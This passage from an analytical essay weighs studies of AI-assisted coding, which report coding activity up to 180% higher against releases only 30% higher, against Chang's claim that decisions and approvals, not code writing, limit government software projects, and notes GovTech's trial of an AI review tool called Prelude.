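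The other study, by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, compared the effect of AI on coding activity, software releases and downloads. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release.

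That fits Chang's claim well, since it is what one would expect if something other than writing code limits projects. But it doesn't show that decisions are the limit. Testing, or fitting new code into an old program, could delay releases just as much, and some of the extra code may have been worth little. The downloads fit another of Chang's remarks, that agents can produce software faster than customers can absorb it, and faster decisions would not remove that limit.

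The researchers expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks. It had already begun to relieve the one in code review at the company studied by He and colleagues. GovTech is also trying an AI review tool, called Prelude, though Chang reports that engineers rated only about half of its comments as good catches or helpful. An AI reviewer can shorten a queue of pull requests, but it can't change a committee's quarterly schedule or who has the authority to approve a purchase.

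Such delays are central to Chang's argument about government, but neither study measured them. To test that argument, GovTech would need to record, for many projects, when a prototype first worked, when each approval began and ended, and when the public could use the service. The studies do not address his other two claims, because neither compared specifications with code as a lasting record or measured how many people a project needs.
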